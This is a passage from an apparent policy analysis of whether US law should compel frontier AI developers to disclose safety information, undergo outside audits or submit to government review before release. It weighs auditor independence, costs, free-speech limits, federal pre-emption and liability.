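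| Measurable quantities | Engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading at the same outlet | Scores on particular tests, but no settled measure of catastrophic risk |
| Independent payment | Gujarat's central fund, as part of a package, cut false reports | Developers usually choose their auditors and often pay them |
| Inspection of auditors | Rechecks in Gujarat and PCAOB inspections | No inspecting body; California's register of auditors is due by 2029 |
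| Enforcement | Gujarat cut off the utilities of the worst polluters, while New York City rarely looked for violations | Fines exist in law, but Illinois's audits have not begun |

An audit system can work without meeting all five. Companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts, but inspection and liability seem to offset some of the conflict of interest. Local Law 144 specified a measurable quantity and set substantial fines, but these achieved little while employers decided for themselves whether the law applied and the city seldom checked. The state laws on frontier AI should avoid part of that problem, because a large developer could not easily dispute its computing power and revenue.

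Legislators could change how auditors are paid fairly quickly by creating a fund and letting a regulator assign the auditors. Inspecting the auditors' work would take longer to set up, because inspectors would need the same scarce skills. How well enforcement works depends partly on the size of the penalty. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the pollution limit usually got milder penalties and did not clean up. The fines in the state AI laws might have as little effect on a large developer.

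Measurement is the hardest condition to meet, because no regulator can get a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is just by ordering researchers to invent one. But a second auditor can already recheck whether a developer ran the tests it promised, much as she could recheck an entry in a company's accounts.

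## Arguments for and against a legal duty

Most people in this dispute agree that outsiders should know more about AI models but disagree about whether the law should make developers tell them. Developers can publish test results, hire auditors or let officials test their models without being legally required to, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Supporters of a legal duty therefore have to show what it would add to these voluntary measures.

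### Who wants what

Mandatory disclosure has support across the political spectrum. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, report incidents and shield whistleblowers on their staff.

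Supporters of mandatory audits want someone to check what developers publish. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that examine company books. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government examine developers itself and also accredit private verifiers. Developers would choose some of these verifiers, but in the plan's final phase the government would assign one for each type of risk.

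Others want the government to review a model before anyone can use it. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days for each review, with the option of taking 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, also calls for mandatory vetting. Written in August 2026, it concedes that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical, but argues that the dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, already existed. Amodei would accept tests by either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

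The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced an accord with six technology companies in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some scholars would regulate the industries that use AI. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that developers can't manage every risk alone and shouldn't have to. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on domestic uses of AI broadly feasible but thinks traditional regulation works less well on development, which is a global contest.

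Regulating uses of AI can burden business as much as regulating models, and often more, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. If a hundred banks use one model for loan summaries, a rule on uses may require all hundred to test it, while a rule on models requires only the developer to do so. But only the banks know their own loan files, so neither rule fully replaces the other.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a compromise in which the industry would police itself through a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper calls for Congress to create a new expert agency with power over safety tests, transparency, competition and data protection.

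### What compulsion could add

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Supporters of regulation see this as evidence that voluntary promises become less reliable as competition increases.

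California's disclosure law was already in force in February but did not prevent the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. A duty to disclose would expose a broken promise, but only a law that itself requires minimum safeguards could stop a developer from abandoning them. Disclosure laws also give developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

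Common rules could also make results comparable. Suppose two developers' summarising models each leave out 4 missed payments in every 1,000 summaries. If one developer counts every omission and the other counts only payments missed in the past year, they might publish rates of 4 and 1. A bank would choose the second model, though it is no better. A law that defined the measure would prevent this, but the three state laws on frontier models define no such measures.

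The third argument is that a legal duty would make careful developers less likely to lose customers to less careful competitors. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, delays a model by two months to repeat a safety test. If its competitors skip the test, they can win customers during those months. If every developer has to run the test, Larkfield loses much less by being careful. Developers could try to achieve the same result by agreement, but they would risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A statute could set a common pace without such an agreement, although it would not bind developers outside its reach.

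### The record of voluntary arrangements

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. President Trump created his first major voluntary scheme by executive order on 2 June 2026. Developers could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly provided for 90-day reviews, but the White House shelved it in May after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it.

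On 4 August officials told a handful of technology firms that the government would not publish the framework for these reviews, Semafor reported. People in the industry worried that firms that had missed the briefing would not take part because they knew too little about the framework. A bank whose supplier announced that a model had been through a government review could not tell what officials had tested or how well the model had done. The Federation of American Scientists adds that companies face no legally enforceable penalty for departing from the framework.

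The administration has also compelled developers without a new statute. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Any assessment of the voluntary system has to include these episodes, because developers negotiated knowing that the government could restrict them.

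Under the accord of 29 September, each of the six companies agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor and have independent board members oversee the results. The accord contemplates turning these steps into law only "over time". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

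Officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, and they fall a year before Illinois's first audit duty. Outsiders will soon know whether all six companies have hired auditors, but they may not learn what the auditors find, because the reports go to the companies' boards. A bank would also need to know how much access each auditor had, since a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that only reads documents.

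### Auditing before there are agreed standards

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, Keith reports.

Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that the law often requires audits before standards exist. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but the American accountants' institute did not start its series of bulletins on accounting rules until 1939. Because companies had to buy audits, accountants had a reason to agree on rules.

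The same history also supports Schruers. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had reported about $19 million in stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the stock in the warehouses, because standard practice did not require it. Investors had relied for several years on audits that missed the fraud.

An AI audit could create false confidence. A bank that checks one loan summary in ten by hand might stop when it hears that its supplier has passed an audit, even if the auditor never tested loan summaries. Voluntary audits carry this danger too, but customers may trust an audit more if the law requires it. Legislators could reduce the danger by making auditors state which model they tested, what access they had and which risks they did not assess, though busy customers may still look only at whether the supplier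 passed.

Another objection is that a law may lock in immature methods. A statute written in 2025 might have required developers to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI found in February 2026 to be badly flawed. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, a problem he connects with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control. Legislators who wait for better information may therefore find AI harder to regulate.

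One answer is to put the aim in the statute and let an agency update the tests. New York's new AI office can already add reporting rules without another vote. But the agency then needs staff who understand the tests, and Third Way notes that observers across the political spectrum consider the federal testing centre understaffed.

Definitions can also go out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that defining frontier models too broadly will burden fairly harmless ones. In Europe, unclear wording may already have weakened a duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

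### What compliance would cost

An audit costs roughly the same for a large developer as for a very large one, so it takes a bigger share of the smaller company's revenue. The table below uses rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues of $600,000 for the most expensive limited audit and $1 million for a moderate one. They estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, so the table's figure of $5 million is an assumption.

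| Developer's yearly revenue | Limited audit | Moderate audit | High-assurance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6% | 10% | 50% |
| $500 million | 0.12% | 0.2% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.012% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Illinois requires audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million. Even a high-assurance audit would cost these developers less than 1% of revenue, though it could ruin the smallest company in the table. The estimates are uncertain, and a developer would also spend staff time answering the auditor's questions.

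Critics sometimes cite much larger figures. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Comments on AI Action Plan* refers to studies that put the cost of differing state privacy laws at up to $112 billion a year. Those laws apply to ordinary businesses across the economy, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a few AI developers.

Delays in assessment may hurt a small developer more than fees do. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, compares AI assessors to bridge inspectors. It argues that if only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban. A new developer may run out of money during a wait that a large one can survive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby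 for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat".

The newsletter acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated this difficulty. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether those frameworks are adequate. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, would be exempt from this second check. The Government Accountability Office would examine the market for assessors every year.

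These exemptions protect small developers, but a start-up that builds a dangerous model on a small budget would avoid the strictest checks. A developer close to a threshold might also slow its growth to stay below it.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, provided the duty was reasonable and not too burdensome. Opponents of an AI disclosure law would argue that it requires companies to disclose more than such facts.

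Online platforms have won two First Amendment cases against California in the federal appeals court for the western states. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California agreed the next year not to enforce that part of the law. The other law required online businesses to assess the risk that children would see harmful material. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court kept that duty suspended, even though the assessments were for state officials, not the public.

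In 2022 another appeals court ruled partly against the platforms. It let Florida require them to publish their content rules, but not to give a thorough explanation each time they removed a post. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2024 for other reasons and sent the case back.

Courts have so far settled little in the AI cases. xAI sued in December 2025 over a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the statute while the case continued. xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's broader AI law, but Colorado replaced that law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

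The risk to a frontier AI law probably depends on what a developer has to state. The amount of computation used in training and a test score are facts, but whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgement, as the assessments of risks to children were. California could reply that help with building a biological weapon differs from the lawful material in the platform cases, and that its frontier law lets developers choose their own words. Audit requirements may be safer still, because a developer can open its records to an auditor without expressing an opinion, though in Illinois it must publish a summary of the auditor's conclusions.

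Constitutional problems do not have to rule out a transparency law. In *my senate testimony about platform transparency* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022), a witness who supports such laws expects legislators to get them right only through slow, detailed work and repeated revision.

### Rivalry with China

In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, compares costly state rules to America shooting itself in the foot as the AI race begins. On this view, Chinese developers with no such duties will gain an advantage from the time and money American developers spend on them, and the United States will then depend on AI it cannot inspect at all.

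How much time a developer loses depends on the duty. Publishing a safety framework or undergoing a yearly audit need not delay any release. A government review would, but the delays need not add up. If Larkfield trains its next model while officials review the current one, every release comes 30 days late, whether it is the first or the tenth. If reviewers demand changes that require new training, the delay could be much longer. Whether a month matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

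Some transparency rules could help the United States compete. An auditor who finds a weakness in a developer's security may prevent Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. But a public report could reveal useful methods. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's findings on the pace of its research.

### When a review becomes a licence

The government may come to control releases even if a law or order calls its reviews voluntary. Thierer told Semafor that the Trump administration's unpublished framework was turning into a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks such reviews are risky for a wealthy developer and impossible for a start-up that releases open models.

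The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants limits on this power. It argues that any attempt to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overturn the restriction. A statute could impose these limits on a power officials already use informally, as they did in June.

Opponents can reply that a statute would also make the power permanent. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises a bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before release. According to the magazine, the department could nationalise a model it considered too dangerous, and that possibility would discourage anyone from building a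 very good one.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives both sides reason to worry about political pressure. A government with the power to block releases might use it against a company whose views it disliked. Amodei, who supports such a power, wants Congress to limit it to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and to add protections against favouritism.

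### Federal law or state law

Even people who want a legal duty disagree about which government should impose it. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law must override state laws (known as pre-emption) because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Thierer argues that companies have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California and New York end up making policy for the whole country.

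The patchwork is smaller than the number of state bills suggests. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that only 33 of the 276 AI laws states enacted between 2023 and 2025 (12%) regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the others dealt with matters such as research funding and government staff. The three state laws on frontier models are also very similar, so a large developer can reuse much of its paperwork. Thierer's argument is stronger for companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where state rules differ more.

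In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an early attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, and supporters later withdrew a second attempt from the annual defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, complained that it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia also objected in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

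The bill that followed is narrower. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate companies that use AI. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Deciding which laws qualify could be hard. If a federal law required an audit every two years of whether a developer's framework was adequate, and Illinois required a yearly audit of whether the developer followed its framework, a judge would have no obvious way to decide which law protects people more.

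Democrats will control the House from January, but Trump can veto what Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for a light-touch law that both could accept. None of the three speakers on the December panel (Fiefia, Schruers and the privacy advocate Alan Butler) predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

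### Liability, insurance and purchasing

Lawsuits can produce transparency without a law on AI audits. Someone who sues a developer can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a regulator can do the same under existing consumer law. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The White House's AI task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply.

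However, this information usually comes out after the harm, and a settlement can keep it secret. Political support for holding developers liable has also weakened. According to a second report by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several states shifted their efforts from liability towards transparency after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies to run it. In return for taking part, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

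Offering developers protection from lawsuits in return for voluntary certification works only if they fear being sued. Suppose certification costs Larkfield $2 million a year. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over misuse, protection is worth 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year, so it will volunteer. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, protection is worth $1 million a year and it will not. Victims would also lose the right to sue a certified developer, even if the certifier had been careless.

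Insurers have their own reason to inspect. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured because each explosion cost it money. An insurer could similarly offer Larkfield a lower premium for access to its test records. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an insurer may set an arbitrary premium or refuse to cover them. Insurance is more promising for frequent, smaller losses, such as those from faulty loan summaries.

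A government can also demand transparency as a customer. If a state bought Larkfield's model to process benefit claims, its contract could require an outside audit and access to logs. A company could refuse these terms and lose the sale. The FRONTIER Act would leave states' purchasing rules unchanged, so states could still ask for audits this way even if Congress stopped them from passing new audit laws.

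Purchasing has limits too. It reaches only developers that want the contract, and a buyer may use its power to get a more obedient supplier instead of a more open one, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Audit results may also stay confidential, so a private bank using the same model would learn nothing from them.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. By February 2027 outsiders should know whether the accord's signatories met their deadlines. The first Illinois audits will show what an audit costs and whether auditors find anything that developers had not disclosed. Researchers could measure how long government reviews delay releases if officials published the dates. If audits prove cheap and revealing, that would undercut the objection that they are expensive and useless. The case for requiring them would weaken if auditors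 found nothing for years while serious faults came to light in other ways.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two legislators agree that government review would cost $150 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Both calculate an expected saving of 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year. One votes against the review because it costs more than that. The other votes for it because she would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do when they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

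People also differ about whom to trust with power they cannot fully check. A libertarian may fear a government that can block a model more than a company that hides a fault, while a supporter of Gottheimer's bill may fear the company more. Both have to decide who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is poor. Amodei would make developers show that a frontier model meets safety standards before release, as aircraft makers must. *Reason* puts more weight on the enormous gains AI might bring, which this requirement would delay.
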